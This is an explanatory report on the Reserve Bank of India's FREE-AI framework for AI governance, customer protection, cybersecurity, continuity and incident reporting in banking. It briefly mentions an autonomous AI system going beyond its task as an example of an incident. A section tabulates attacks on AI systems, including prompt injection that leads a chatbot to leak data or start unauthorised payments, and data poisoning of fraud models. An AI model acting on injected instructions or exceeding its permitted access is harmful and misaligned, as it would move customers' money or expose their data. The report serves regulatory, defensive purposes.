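# Governance, protection and assurance in the Reserve Bank of India's FREE-AI report

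## The committee, its evidence and the standing of its recommendations

FREE-AI, the Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence, is a set of principles and recommendations on how banks and other financial institutions in India should use AI. An expert committee wrote it for the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, which published it on 13 August 2025. The *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) contains 26 recommendations. Half aim to spread the use of AI in finance and half to contain its risks.

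The RBI writes and enforces the rules for banks and many other lenders, and an institution under those rules is called a regulated entity. The Reserve Bank of India's *Regulation, Supervision and Financial Stability* (2026), a chapter of its annual report, lists eleven types, ranging from commercial banks and small co-operative banks to non-banking financial companies, which lend without a banking licence, and credit information companies, which keep records of how borrowers repay. Insurers and securities firms have other regulators. Most of the risk recommendations are addressed to regulated entities, and a company does not become one merely by selling them AI software.

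### The committee and its mandate

The RBI announced the committee on 6 December 2024, alongside its monetary policy statement, and appointed eight members on 26 December. Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a professor of computer science at IIT Bombay, was the chair. The other members were Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI school at IIT Madras; Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank; Abhishek Singh of the electronics and information technology ministry; the lawyer Rahul Matthan; Anjani Rathor of HDFC Bank; Sree Hari Nagaralu of Microsoft India; and Suvendu Pati of the RBI's FinTech Department, who was the secretary.

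The Reserve Bank of India set out the committee's terms of reference in *Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement (FREE) of Artificial Intelligence(AI)* (2024), the press release that named its members. It asked the committee to assess how widely AI was used in finance, review how other countries regulate it, identify its risks, and recommend a governance framework and the resulting compliance requirements. The committee had six months from its first meeting to do this.

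After hearing from the industry and reading the survey responses, the committee chose to emphasise fostering innovation, an aim it added itself. Thirteen of the 26 recommendations serve that aim. The choice of people it heard from may have influenced this decision. The annexes list 19 parties that met the committee and 58 that met its secretariat, including banks, non-bank lenders, technology companies, consultancies and law firms. Neither list includes a consumer organisation or a co-operative bank, although several recommendations aim to help customers and small institutions. Co-operative banks did take part in one of the surveys.

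### Sutras, pillars and legal standing

The committee based its framework on seven principles, which it called sutras after the Sanskrit word for thread: trust is the foundation; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability.

The accountability sutra matters most for the risk half of the framework. It makes an institution that deploys AI fully responsible for the resulting decisions, however autonomous the system, and the institution cannot pass that responsibility to the model or algorithm. A bank whose credit model wrongly refuses a loan is as responsible as it would be if a loan officer had refused it. The graded liability proposal keeps this duty to customers, but supervisors would treat a first failure more leniently if safeguards were in place.

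"Innovation over restraint" is harder to interpret. The committee said that, all other things being equal, responsible innovation should take priority over "cautionary restraint". Taken strictly, this is only a tie-breaker, and other things are rarely equal when a bank is deciding whether to automate its lending. The committee also called trust non-negotiable, and it did not say which sutra should prevail when two conflict. It leaned towards innovation because, as it argued earlier in the report, failing to adopt AI is itself a risk. It argued that criminals already use AI, that AI tools are often the only effective way to counter them, and that lenders that avoid AI may keep missing people whom conventional credit scoring cannot assess.

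The report groups its 26 recommendations under six pillars. Infrastructure, policy and capacity contain numbers 1 to 13, which cover matters such as shared data, computing power and training. The other three pillars, governance (14 to 17), protection (18 to 22) and assurance (23 to 26), deal with risk. Graded liability (8) and a standing committee to advise the RBI (9) fall under policy, although the risk measures depend on both.

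The committee's recommendations are not binding. A regulated entity acquires a new duty only when the RBI itself issues rules. The RBI's press release on the report, *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework* (2025), summarised the document and announced that it was available on the RBI website. In it, the RBI neither accepted any recommendation nor set a date for responding. The report's wording can mislead readers about its legal force, because it uses "must" for governing data and models and strengthening cybersecurity, but "should" for adopting an AI policy and a consumer protection framework. Neither verb creates a legal duty.

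The committee labelled each recommendation with who should act and either "short term" or "medium term", but it did not define these terms or give dates for them. Eleven of the thirteen recommendations in the risk half are medium-term. The other two, the AI inventory with its sector-wide repository (23) and public disclosure of AI use (25), are short-term. An institution's inventory should record each system's risk level according to the board-approved AI policy, but that policy (14) is medium-term. An institution that followed the labels would therefore have to rate its systems before it had adopted the rules for rating them.

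The RBI has since acted on part of the advice through the model-risk guidance of 3 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*, further AI-specific requirements may follow, but there is no timetable.

### What the surveys found

The case for the risk half rests largely on two surveys that the RBI ran in early 2025. Many of the survey questions concerned models, which are procedures that turn data into an estimate or a decision. A credit model, for example, may turn a borrower's income and repayment history into a probability of default. Validation means checking that a model performs as required for its intended use. Drift is a decline in a model's performance because the data, or the relationships in them, have changed. A credit model built on years of steady growth may misjudge borrowers in a sudden downturn, yet continue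 to produce scores with no outward sign of a problem.

The RBI's Department of Supervision ran the larger survey between February and May 2025, asking 612 supervised entities a short set of questions about AI use, technical infrastructure and governance. These entities held close to 90% of the sector's assets, and 127 of them (20.8%) were using or developing AI.

That percentage counts every institution equally, whatever its size. Many of the 612 were small, and adoption was closely tied to size, with larger institutions more likely to use AI. No urban co-operative bank in the smallest tier reported any use, and the share stayed below 10% in the next two tiers. Among 171 non-banking financial companies it was 27%. Asset reconstruction companies, which buy and recover bad loans, reported none. Because larger banks had adopted AI more widely, the share of Indian customers whose bank used it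 was probably well above a fifth. But the definition of adoption was broad. An institution counted if it had a single use case, even one still in development, and many of the systems were simple rule-based programs that do not learn from data.

The FinTech Department's survey, conducted between January and May 2025, covered fewer entities in more depth. It included 76 entities, among them selected banks and non-bank lenders, fintechs and technology companies, and staff followed up with the chief technology or digital officers of 55 of them. Of the entities surveyed, 67% were exploring at least one use of generative AI, mostly in experiments such as internal chatbots for employees. They were reluctant to use these systems with customers, citing the sensitivity of the data, bias and the difficulty of explaining outputs. A large majority also wanted a regulatory framework. The committee gives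 the figure as 85%, or 68 respondents, but 68 out of 76 would be 89%.

The surveyed institutions reported 583 AI applications in production or development. Customer support accounted for 15.6%, credit underwriting for 13.7%, sales and marketing for 11.8% and cybersecurity for 10.6%. The committee said that these functions typically involved lower risks, but its recommendations give credit underwriting as an example of a high-risk use. By that classification, the roughly 80 underwriting applications were high-risk.

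The figures on controls are the most important for what follows. They come from the 127 institutions that reported using or developing AI.

| Control | Purpose | Share of the 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | Refits a model to newer data | 37% |
| Bias and fairness testing | Looks for unjustified differences between groups of customers | 35%, during development only |
| Human involvement in decisions | Lets a person review or correct outputs | 28% |
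| Drift monitoring | Detects declining performance | 21% |
| Audit logs | Record what a system did, for later inspection | 18% |
| Interpretation tools | Estimate which inputs drove a particular output | 15% |
| Regular audits | Check systems and their controls at intervals | 14% |
| Real-time performance monitoring | Reveals failures as they happen | 14% |
| Bias mitigation protocols | Set out how to correct a bias once found | 10% |

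Some of the gaps compound each other. At least 16% of the institutions retrained their models periodically without monitoring for drift, so they did not measure whether, or how fast, the models were deteriorating. Bias testing that stops at deployment will miss bias that appears later, when the mix of applicants changes. Without logs, an institution facing a complaint may be unable to reconstruct how its system reached the decision.

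The numbers need some care because the institutions reported on themselves. The group of 127 also includes some that were still building their first system and had nothing in operation to log or monitor, so the shares probably understate the controls around live systems. The published figures don't show by how much.

Board-level oversight was also limited. About a third of respondents, mainly large public and private sector banks, had some board-level framework for AI, and about a quarter had formal processes for handling AI incidents or failures. The committee did not specify which respondents these fractions refer to, but it is almost certainly not all 612, because a third of 612 is more than the number of institutions with any AI. Most institutions also lacked a dedicated policy for the data used to train models and relied on their existing IT, cybersecurity and privacy policies.

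All of this describes the first half of 2025. TelecomLive's *AI adoption in Indian financial services still nascent* reported that the government's Economic Survey for 2025–26 still used the RBI's figure of 21% and described adoption in financial services as being at an early stage. Business Standard's *Indian banks bet on AI but hold back on scale* (2026) covers a newer survey, in which the banking technology firm Zeta polled 40 senior executives at 18 major banks and non-bank lenders. Seven in ten chief data officers said their banks were actively using AI, and 30% had deployed it at scale. Use was concentrated in tasks that staff can review, such as customer support, fraud detection and document handling, and was much lower for high-consequence decisions.

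The 21% and 70% figures are not directly comparable. Zeta sells technology to banks, its sample was small, and it surveyed only large institutions, which were already ahead in 2025. The results suggest that AI has become part of daily operations at big banks. But Business Standard gives no figures for logs, audits or drift monitoring, so the reported results don't show whether controls have kept pace.

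### What existing rules already covered

The RBI has taken a technology-neutral approach, so its rules on lending, outsourcing, cybersecurity and customer service apply whatever tools an institution uses, including AI. Its digital lending rules, for instance, require lenders to assess creditworthiness in a way that others can audit. The committee argued that this requirement can extend to AI models and so prevent lenders from relying on "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can inspect. Cybersecurity rules on access control and audit trails do not mention AI, but they can likewise extend to it.

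The committee's reading of the outsourcing rules has the largest practical consequences. Under those rules, an institution remains liable for any function it outsources. According to the committee, a bank that uses another company's model in its own operations is not outsourcing, and the bank's internal governance and risk policies apply. A bank that hires a company that uses AI to perform a service is outsourcing. So a bank that licenses a credit-scoring model for its own loan officers is not outsourcing, but a bank that pays a contractor to handle customer calls is, even if the contractor uses a chatbot to answer them.

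Both situations leave gaps. The committee acknowledged that outsourcing agreements do not currently address AI governance, accountability or data confidentiality explicitly. When a bank buys a model for its own use, the vendor checks in the outsourcing rules do not apply, even though the committee warned elsewhere that institutions often have little visibility into their vendors' internal controls and even less into their subcontractors'. The distinction is also hard to apply to a model that runs on the vendor's servers and answers queries over the internet, since this could fairly be described as using a tool or as buying a service, and the committee's two cases do not settle which.

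In Annexure IV of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) report, the committee suggested additions to seven sets of RBI rules. Outsourcing contracts could require vendors and their subcontractors to disclose their use of AI, and could include clauses on algorithmic bias. Banks' cyber risk assessments could cover model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model or the data it learns from. Digital lenders could audit for fairness and tell borrowers when AI assesses their credit. Under the customer service rules, banks could tell customers that they are dealing with AI and give them a way to contest its decisions. The remaining suggestions concern testing fraud-detection models for accuracy and bias, and limiting what autonomous AI systems can access. Almost all the annexure's suggestions use "may", which is weaker than the language of the report's recommendations.

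Parts of this annexure were out of date when it appeared. It refers to the digital lending guidelines of September 2022, but the RBI had replaced them with consolidated directions on 8 May 2025, three months before it published the report. On 28 November 2025, the RBI merged more than 11,000 regulatory instructions into 244 Master Directions, its main form of standing rule, and repealed 9,445 circulars. The annexure's paragraph numbers are therefore unreliable for finding the current rules, at least those that the Department of Regulation administers. The merger did not take up the committee's suggestions. The RBI describes it as an "as-is" exercise that reorganised the existing instructions without reviewing their content.

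## Governance: board policy, data, model lifecycle and product approval

In Recommendations 14 to 17, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) committee set out how an institution should control AI internally. The board should adopt a policy that rates each use of AI by risk. The institution should then control the data its systems use, check its models from design to retirement, and have people other than the developers approve each product. In 2026, the RBI covered much of this in guidance on all types of models and proposed separate rules on data.

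### The board's AI policy

Indian banks already have board-approved policies on credit, cybersecurity and outsourcing, and Recommendation 14 adds one on AI. The committee was concerned that, without an AI policy, teams within the same bank would reach different views of how much risk was acceptable, and the board might not know what risks the bank was running.

Annexure V outlines the policy in eight parts: purpose and scope, principles, governance roles, lifecycle management, data, risk controls, vendors and policy review. The part on risk controls mostly lists questions to answer before deploying a system, such as whether its outputs are fair and accurate, whether it could reveal confidential information, and whether customers can challenge decisions that harm them. The annexure suggests reviewing the policy at least once a year.

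This outline, in Annexure V, omits parts of the recommendation it is meant to support. The committee wanted the policy to set the institution's risk appetite (how much risk the board will accept) and to classify AI uses as low, medium or high risk, but the outline mentions neither. It covers liability only in connection with vendors, although Recommendation 14 calls for a liability framework. A small lender that copied the outline would have an AI policy without the risk levels that many of the committee's other controls depend on.

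The board's risk management committee, or a similar body, would identify and reduce AI risks. An institution could also set up an AI adoption committee, or use an existing technology committee, to coordinate its business, risk, compliance and technology teams. The policy would cover employees' use of off-the-shelf tools, for example to draft documents. The FREE-AI committee recognised that qualified AI experts are hard to find and suggested giving institutions two to three years to bring them in. Until then, some boards would be approving policies without enough expertise to judge them well.

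### Low, medium and high risk

The risk level depends on how a use affects customers, how critical it is and how much harm it could do. The committee gave examples of each level, such as a program that summarises internal documents, which is low-risk because its mistakes have limited effects. The rating applies to the use rather than the software, so the same program could be rated higher if a loan officer relied on it to summarise applicants' files, because an omission could lead to someone being refused a loan.

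The committee rated customer chatbots medium-risk when they provide "preliminary assistance", but rated autonomous AI systems that handle customer interactions high-risk. A chatbot that answers customers without an employee involved seems to fit both descriptions, because the committee described autonomous systems as carrying out tasks that would otherwise have required a person. The most workable boundary is probably whether the system can act on an account, though the committee did not draw this line. A chatbot that explains how to block a card would then be medium-risk, and one that blocks the card itself would be high-risk. Fraud detection has the same problem. It is on the medium-risk list, but a system that rejects payments without human review is making financial decisions, which the committee rated high-risk.

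Credit underwriting is high-risk because errors can seriously affect customers or the financial system. The committee also listed it among lower-risk functions, which may be partly because the survey's underwriting category was broad. It included software that extracts data from loan documents as well as models that score applicants for personal loans and credit cards. Some of these uses may deserve a lower rating, although a misread income figure can also lead to a wrongly refused loan.

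The classification is only indicative. Each institution would write its own, so two banks could treat the same chatbot differently. Institutions also have a reason to rate their systems low, because a lower rating means fewer checks. The committee wanted institutions to review their ratings periodically, but it did not propose that anyone outside the institution approve them. Supervisors would see the ratings afterwards, in the AI inventory.

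### Data, from collection to deletion

Recommendation 15 covers the data that AI systems learn from and use. Institutions would need controls on how they collect, access, use, keep and delete this data, and would have to comply with the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, India's data privacy law. The committee also wanted the data to be relevant, fairly representative and ethically sourced.

Representative data is hard to obtain in lending. A bank knows whether its past borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it turned away would have. A model trained on the bank's records therefore learns little about the people the bank used to refuse, including some whom the committee hoped AI would bring into the financial system. The committee did not specify which population the data should represent.

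Deletion is also difficult, because erasing a customer's record from a database does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. The committee did not address whether the bank should then retrain the model. Researchers in machine unlearning are working on ways to remove this influence, and the government's IndiaAI Mission has selected projects in this area.

The committee wanted institutions that use open-source or external models to keep sensitive data in secure environments under their own control. That rules out pasting customer records into a public chatbot. It is less clear whether a server rented from a cloud provider is under the institution's control, and 35% of survey respondents used the public cloud.

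Most of the surveyed institutions lacked systems for tracing where their data came from and how it had changed. In July 2026 the RBI proposed a data governance framework that could help, though it covers data in general and not only AI. According to the ANI news agency's *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026), institutions would need a board-level data governance committee and a "single source of truth" for data elements, such as one authoritative version of a customer's income. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to appoint data owners, data stewards, data custodians* (2026) reports that they would also appoint people to those three roles. In common usage, an owner is accountable for a set of data, a steward looks after its quality and a custodian runs the systems that store it. The consultation closed on 17 August, and the RBI does not appear to have issued a final version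 by early December.

### Model controls and autonomous systems

Recommendation 16 covers a model from design to decommissioning. For a credit underwriting model, a bank would first record what the model is for, how it works and how well it should perform. It would then validate the model, whether built in-house or bought. Once the model was in use, staff would test it periodically, monitor it for drift, bias and unexplained behaviour, and have a fallback ready. They would record and report any errant behaviour. The bank would replace or retire the model when it became outdated or no longer complied with the rules.

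The committee set no thresholds, so each bank would decide when a fall in a model's accuracy required action. The recommendation also does not specify who should validate a model, so developers could check their own work. Many banks would have little experience with monitoring, since few of the surveyed institutions monitored for drift.

Further conditions apply to autonomous AI systems, which might process loans, choose investments or make payments. Before deploying one, an institution should test it, write operating procedures and define which tasks it may perform alone. The institution may exempt routine or low-risk tasks from human oversight, but not medium- or high-risk ones. Customers should fully understand the consequences before they use such a system. The institution remains liable for the system's mistakes.

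The committee rated autonomous systems that move customers' money as high-risk, but it did not define what counts as human oversight of them. A system is no longer autonomous if an employee has to approve every payment, but thousands of payments could go out before anyone notices a fault if the employee only watches a dashboard. Every bank that wants such a system will have to choose an arrangement between these extremes.

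The committee also wanted AI systems to be "capable of being terminated instantly" if they threatened significant harm. This is one of its most concrete safety measures, but it appears in a paragraph on cybersecurity, not in any of the 26 recommendations, so anyone who reads only the summary will miss it. Shutting a system down does not reverse the payments it has already made. The committee came closer to addressing this in its audit advice, where it wanted auditors to confirm that an institution could stop, pause or unwind an AI-driven process.

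### Approval before launch

Under Recommendation 17, an institution would put all AI-enabled products and solutions through its existing product approval process, with added checks specific to AI. Reviewers would examine the data, sample outputs at random, consult subject experts and back-test the model by running it on past cases with known outcomes. They should be independent of the teams that develop and deploy the system, because those teams have an interest in seeing it launched. The committee also encouraged institutions to create internal sandboxes, where staff can test a system before customers use it.

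Reviewers would check whether a model excludes sensitive attributes and whether it is fair, but these two checks can conflict. Excluding religion, for example, does not guarantee fairness, because other data, such as an address, can act as a substitute for it. A bank that holds no data on religion will also struggle to test whether its model treats religious groups differently. It could make the data available only to testers and keep it out of the model, but the committee did not discuss this option.

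Annexure V applies product approval to "any AI application", which includes an internal document summariser. The committee described lighter audits for low-risk uses, but not a lighter form of approval.

### The RBI's model-risk guidance

The RBI had begun to address model risk before it appointed the committee. In August 2024 it published a draft circular, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit*, which covered only models used for credit decisions. The circular seems never to have taken effect. It would have repealed a chapter of the RBI's 2002 guidance on credit risk, but the RBI was still proposing to replace that chapter in June 2026.

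The RBI published a much broader proposal, the draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), on 24 June and invited comments until 24 July. In the accompanying notice, *RBI invites public comments on the draft ‘Guidance on Regulatory Principles’* (2026), it cited the 2024 circular and the FREE-AI report as background. It issued the final guidance on 3 December.

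| | August 2024 draft | June 2026 draft | December 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Credit models | All models, including AI | All models, including AI |
| Approval by a board committee | Every credit model, and changes to its inputs or assumptions | High-risk models | High-risk models |
| Minimum yearly check | Validation of each model | Review of each model's risk level | Review of each model's risk level |
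| Independent validation of vendors' models | Yes | Yes, even if the vendor has certified the model | Yes, even if the vendor has certified the model |
| Power to stop a model | Not mentioned | Override, suspension or deactivation, including a "kill switch" | Intervention, override, suspension or deactivation |
| Time to comply | Three months, or six to validate existing models | None given | None reported |

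The June draft defines a model broadly enough to include a spreadsheet that a lender uses to set loan rates. The board approves a framework for managing model risk, and institutions rate each model by its importance and complexity. For AI models, institutions also consider how much they rely on the outputs and how much autonomy they allow the model. A low-risk score on one factor should not cancel out a high-risk score on another, so a model that decides thousands of loans cannot be rated low-risk merely because it is simple.

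The draft also fills some gaps in the committee's advice. Whoever validates a model must be independent of the people who develop, own or use it, and a model must be validated and approved again after a material change. But the draft gives no examples of low-, medium- or high-risk uses, so it doesn't help a bank decide how to rate its chatbot. It also puts AI under the same board-approved framework as other models, rather than proposing a separate AI policy of the kind in Recommendation 14.

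The draft follows the committee's wording most closely on human oversight. Business Today reported in *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) that no AI model should operate unless the institution could shut it down immediately. The draft is less strict. It lists kill switches among the mechanisms for human oversight but doesn't say how quickly they must work, whereas the committee wanted termination to be instant. The RBI usefully added that the people in charge of the switch need enough expertise to challenge a model, and that institutions should allow for their tendency to trust its outputs too readily or to tire of making decisions.

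The final guidance closely follows the June draft on all the points EconoTimes reported, including the risk committee's role, vendors' models and human oversight. The power to deactivate a system is much the same as a kill switch, though EconoTimes did not use that term.

The bigger change came between 2024 and 2026, when the RBI moved from orders to guidance. The 2024 circular used "shall" for lenders' duties and cited the RBI's powers under three statutes. The June draft mostly uses "should" and cites no statutory powers, and the RBI's Directions override it if the two conflict. The final document is still guidance, so it probably describes what supervisors expect without creating duties the RBI can enforce directly. A bank that ignored it could still face difficult questions at its next inspection. EconoTimes reported no start date or transition period, and the June draft contains neither.

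### Autonomous systems under rules for models

In DSCI (2026), the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, called the June draft the first comprehensive framework of its kind. The research firm Chartis, in *The RBI's Enterprise-wide MRM Principles*, ranked it among the most significant developments in model governance worldwide. The draft's breadth is a strength, but the RBI designed it around models that take in data and produce a result for the institution to use. An autonomous AI system may combine several models with access to accounts and payment systems. It may cause harm through what it is permitted to do, even if each model works as intended.

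RBI Deputy Governor Swaminathan J. made a similar point in a speech that the central bank published on 7 December, four days after the guidance, though he was not criticising it. Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026) reported his argument that these systems require banks to "think beyond conventional model governance". Banks need to establish what a system may do, enforce those limits and let customers monitor, restrict or revoke its authority.

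Parts of the June draft apply to autonomous systems. Institutions should consider autonomy when they rate a model, record how their models depend on one another, and control the risks from connections to outside software. The draft's access controls protect the model from unauthorised people but do not limit what the model itself can access. The committee was more specific and wanted institutions to define the tasks that a system could perform alone. In Annexure IV, it also suggested access controls for autonomous AI.

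Swaminathan also raised a case that rules for a bank's own models cannot cover, in which a customer gives a personal AI assistant their bank login and it makes a payment the customer never intended. The bank did not choose, validate or deploy the assistant, and its monitoring system may register only a transaction with valid credentials. EconoTimes did not report any provisions in the final guidance on autonomous systems of either kind. The RBI has said further AI requirements could follow, and these may cover such systems.

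### Small lenders

The 2026 guidance applies to the smallest non-bank lenders and co-operative banks as well as to the largest commercial banks. Many of these institutions use no AI, but the broad definition of a model in the June draft would still cover their pricing spreadsheets. The RBI proposed in the draft that each institution apply the principles in proportion to its size and complexity and the risk of its models.

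A small lender still needs model owners, a separate function to validate models and an internal audit function to check both. Small lenders are also likely to buy their models, and under the June draft the board's risk committee gives every vendor model enhanced oversight, whatever the model's risk level. A document summariser bought from a vendor could therefore get more of the committee's attention than a medium-risk pricing model built in-house without AI.

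The FREE-AI committee proposed that industry bodies draft a standard AI policy for small lenders without the expertise to write their own, which they would then adapt. This would save on drafting and legal fees, but it would not give these lenders anyone who could validate a credit model. Shared validation would probably help more. If ten co-operative banks buy the same scoring model, one expert team could do most of the technical work for all of them, and each bank would check how the model performs on its own customers. The 2024 circular expressly allowed lenders to hire outside experts for validation. The June draft calls for validation "by the RE" (the regulated entity) and does not make clear whether several lenders could share the work.

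## Protection: customers, cybersecurity, continuity and incident reporting

The committee's governance measures are meant to keep faulty AI systems from reaching customers, while its protection measures deal with the faults and attacks that get through. Recommendations 18, 19, 21 and 22 cover customers' rights, cybersecurity, continuity and incident reporting. Recommendation 8, from the innovation half of the report, covers how supervisors should respond to a failure.

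### Customers and AI decisions

Under Recommendation 18, each institution's board would approve a consumer protection framework. The Reserve Bank of India's committee wanted institutions to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to let them switch to a human representative at any time. Institutions would also run campaigns explaining how they use AI, what rights customers have and how to complain.

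AI systems would contact customers only through channels customers can verify, such as 1601-series phone numbers for voice calls and watermarked pages online. If a bank had taught its customers about the prefix, they would have a reason to hang up on a cloned voice calling from an ordinary mobile number. The committee also wanted to stop firms from falsely claiming to use AI, which a lender might do to make a crude set of rules look more objective than it is.

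The duty to inform applies when customers are "interacting" with AI. That clearly covers a chatbot, but it may not cover a credit model that scores an applicant without any conversation. The committee suggests in Annexure IV that digital lenders disclose AI credit assessments, which would help, but Recommendation 18 does not include this.

A borrower refused by a model should be able to challenge the decision as well as talk to a human. In reviewing existing rules, the committee said it was desirable for institutions to let customers challenge AI decisions and seek clarification, and Annexure IV suggests adding such a process to the customer service rules. Recommendation 18 itself mentions only "accessible recourse mechanisms". A bank can close a complaint by explaining that it followed its procedures, but a challenge should lead someone with authority to look at the application again. That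 person would need to know what data the model used and which inputs drove the result, and few of the surveyed institutions kept logs or used interpretation tools. The sutra "understandable by design" doesn't solve this problem, because it calls for the institution to understand the outcome and does not mention the customer.

The RBI took up part of this in its June 2026 draft guidance on model risk. Under the draft, AI that customers interact with should come with a disclosure, a warning about its limitations and human help on request. Complaint procedures should cover "consumer facing models", a phrase that may leave out a credit model running in the background. The draft contains no right to contest a decision, but it would bar institutions from using "any model that harms consumer". Taken literally, this would rule out every credit model, since all of them wrongly refuse some applicants,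 so supervisors will have to decide how much harm to allow.

RBI Governor Sanjay Malhotra told a banking conference in August that final accountability for decisions lies with the bank, not the algorithm (Raj, 2026, *RBI Governor on AI Adoption*).

### Attacks on AI systems

Under Recommendation 19, institutions should identify the security risks of using AI and strengthen their defences against them. The committee described several attacks that ordinary IT security may miss because the attacker does not need to break into any system.

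| Attack | How it works | Possible consequence for a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The attacker manipulates the data a model learns from | A fraud model learns to treat certain fraudulent payments as legitimate |
| Adversarial input | The attacker crafts an input that misleads a trained model | A forged document or disguised payment passes an automated check |
| Prompt injection | The attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads | A chatbot reveals confidential data or starts a payment that nobody authorised |
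| Model inversion | The attacker reconstructs training data through repeated queries | Customers' credit histories leak |
| Inference attack | The attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data | An outsider learns that someone is a customer of the bank |
| Model copying | The attacker uses a system's answers to build an imitation | A competitor obtains the bank's scoring method |

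The damage from prompt injection depends on what the system can do. A chatbot that only answers questions might give away information, while one with access to payment systems might move money. Limiting a system's access is therefore a useful defence even when some injections succeed.

The committee wanted institutions that use AI extensively, or for high-risk purposes, to look for weaknesses before deployment and to keep looking afterwards. Testing only before launch would miss later changes in the system and in how people attack it. Each retraining brings in new data, which someone may have poisoned. A vendor may update a model even when the bank changes nothing. Once a chatbot is live, attackers can try different wordings until one works.

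Criminals can also use AI to attack banks that don't use it themselves. The committee described personalised phishing emails, deepfake voices that impersonate executives to get payments approved, and fake video that defeats identity checks. It suggested that banks also use AI for defence, for example to spot unusual activity by customers or employees, though the recommendation makes this optional.

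The June draft is more specific than Recommendation 19 about some defences. For AI that customers or other outsiders use, it lists controls against prompt injection and adversarial inputs, detection of unusual usage, and limits on how much a system carries over from one exchange to the next, which make it harder for an attacker to manipulate a chatbot gradually. Hidden instructions can also reach an internal tool, for instance in a document that a loan applicant has uploaded, but only the draft's general provisions on cyber risk and manipulation would cover that tool. The draft does not name data poisoning, model inversion or inference attacks.

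The RBI's public advice to banks on AI-enabled attacks in 2026 was mostly general. In July, Malhotra met the heads of public sector banks and some private banks. He encouraged them to use AI and called for robust cybersecurity, strong internal controls and safeguards against fraud and the misuse of customer data (Mirza, 2026, *RBI urges banks to use AI, strengthen cybersecurity*). Mirza reported no instructions specific to attacks that use AI.

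The RBI demanded more of payment companies. On 5 November it issued cybersecurity directions for non-bank payment system operators, including card networks, payment aggregators and the National Payments Corporation of India. *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment firms amid AI vulnerabilities* (Kawale, 2026) reports that operators must have annual system audits and obtain the source code of critical applications they buy, or arrange for a third party to hold it. Developers must certify that applications are free of vulnerabilities. Large and medium operators had to comply immediately, while small ones have until April 2028.

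These rules suit conventional software better than AI. A conventional program's source code shows how it processes its inputs, but a trained model's behaviour depends mainly on numerical values learned from data, so reading the code will not reveal whether someone poisoned that data. Nor can a developer realistically certify that a language model will resist every prompt injection.

### When a model fails without stopping

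Recommendation 21 covers server outages and also models that keep running while their outputs get worse. The second kind of failure is harder to notice because the service doesn't stop, and the committee wanted institutions to add it to their business continuity plans.

The usual cause is drift. In data drift, the inputs change. A lender that trained its model on salaried employees may start receiving applications from delivery drivers with irregular incomes. In concept drift, the inputs look the same but their meaning changes. An income that once indicated a safe borrower may no longer do so if that borrower's industry is laying people off. It may take months for defaults to reveal the problem, and the lender may never find out about the applicants it wrongly refused.

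The committee proposed mandatory human review and continuous performance monitoring as fallbacks. It also wanted a failing model to be able to mark itself "unavailable" and trigger a backup. This conflicts with the committee's own account of the problem, in which a failing model gives no warning. In practice, a separate monitoring system would have to mark the model unavailable, using limits the bank had set in advance.

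The backup also needs enough capacity. Suppose a bank's model makes 50,000 credit decisions a month and an employee needs 15 minutes to make one by hand. Replacing the model would take 12,500 hours of work a month, or about 78 full-time employees. A bank that has reassigned most of its loan officers cannot find that many quickly. The committee recommended drills that simulate data drift and concept drift, and these could expose the shortage if staff carried out the manual process as part of the drill.

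The committee also suggested that people periodically check a sample of AI decisions, for example 1%. At a bank whose AI makes 50,000 decisions a month, that would be 500. If the model's error rate rose from 2% to 5%, the expected number of errors in the sample would rise from 10 to 25. At the old rate, chance alone would produce 25 or more errors less than once in 10,000 months, so the bank would have good reason to investigate.

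The same percentage works badly for a small lender. With 2,000 decisions a month, staff would review only 20, and the expected number of errors would rise from 0.4 to 1. Even after the rise, they would have about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of finding no errors. Finding one would be only weak evidence of a rise, because staff would find at least one error in about a third of months at the old rate. To match the larger bank's sample of 500, the small lender would have to review a quarter of its decisions each month. A minimum number of reviews would therefore be a better rule than a fixed percentage.

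These calculations assume that the bank picks decisions at random and that reviewers recognise every error. If reviewers caught only half the errors, the larger bank would expect its count to rise from 5 to 12 or 13, which is a weaker signal. Reviewers who can see the model's answer may also tend to agree with it, so it would be better for them to decide before seeing it.

A random sample can also miss the committee's own example of a silent failure, a biased model that keeps denying service to one group. If the group makes up 2% of applicants, a sample of 500 will contain about 10 of its members. Suppose the error rate for this group rises from 2% to 30% and stays at 2% for everyone else. The expected number of errors in the sample rises only from 10 to about 13, well within normal variation. To detect this, the bank would have to sample more heavily from groups it thought were at risk.

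The June draft includes performance degradation in continuity planning and lists manual work, substitute models and backup arrangements as possible fallbacks. It also calls for people to review outputs periodically, as does the final guidance, according to EconoTimes. The draft does not specify a sample size or require drills.

### Reporting AI incidents

Under Recommendation 22, financial regulators would set up a system for reporting AI incidents. The committee defined an AI incident as a malfunction or unpredictable behaviour that may cause harm or breach safety, fairness or privacy. Its examples include a biased lending model, a fraud detector that criminals have learned to evade and an autonomous system that goes beyond its task.

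The incident reporting system would have three tiers. Institutions would detect and report incidents, financial regulators would combine reports from across the sector, and forums of regulators would coordinate the national response. Combining reports matters most when institutions share a supplier. If five banks use the same fraud model and each sees a small rise in missed fraud, each may blame its own data, but a regulator with all five reports could trace the fault to the vendor.

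Annexure VI contains a sample form for reporting AI incidents. An institution would enter when the incident happened, when staff detected it, who is submitting the report, what the AI was for, which model it used and whether a vendor was involved. It would then describe what the model should have done, what it did instead and how staff found out. The remaining fields cover who was affected, the estimated impact, the suspected cause, the immediate response and whether the incident is over.

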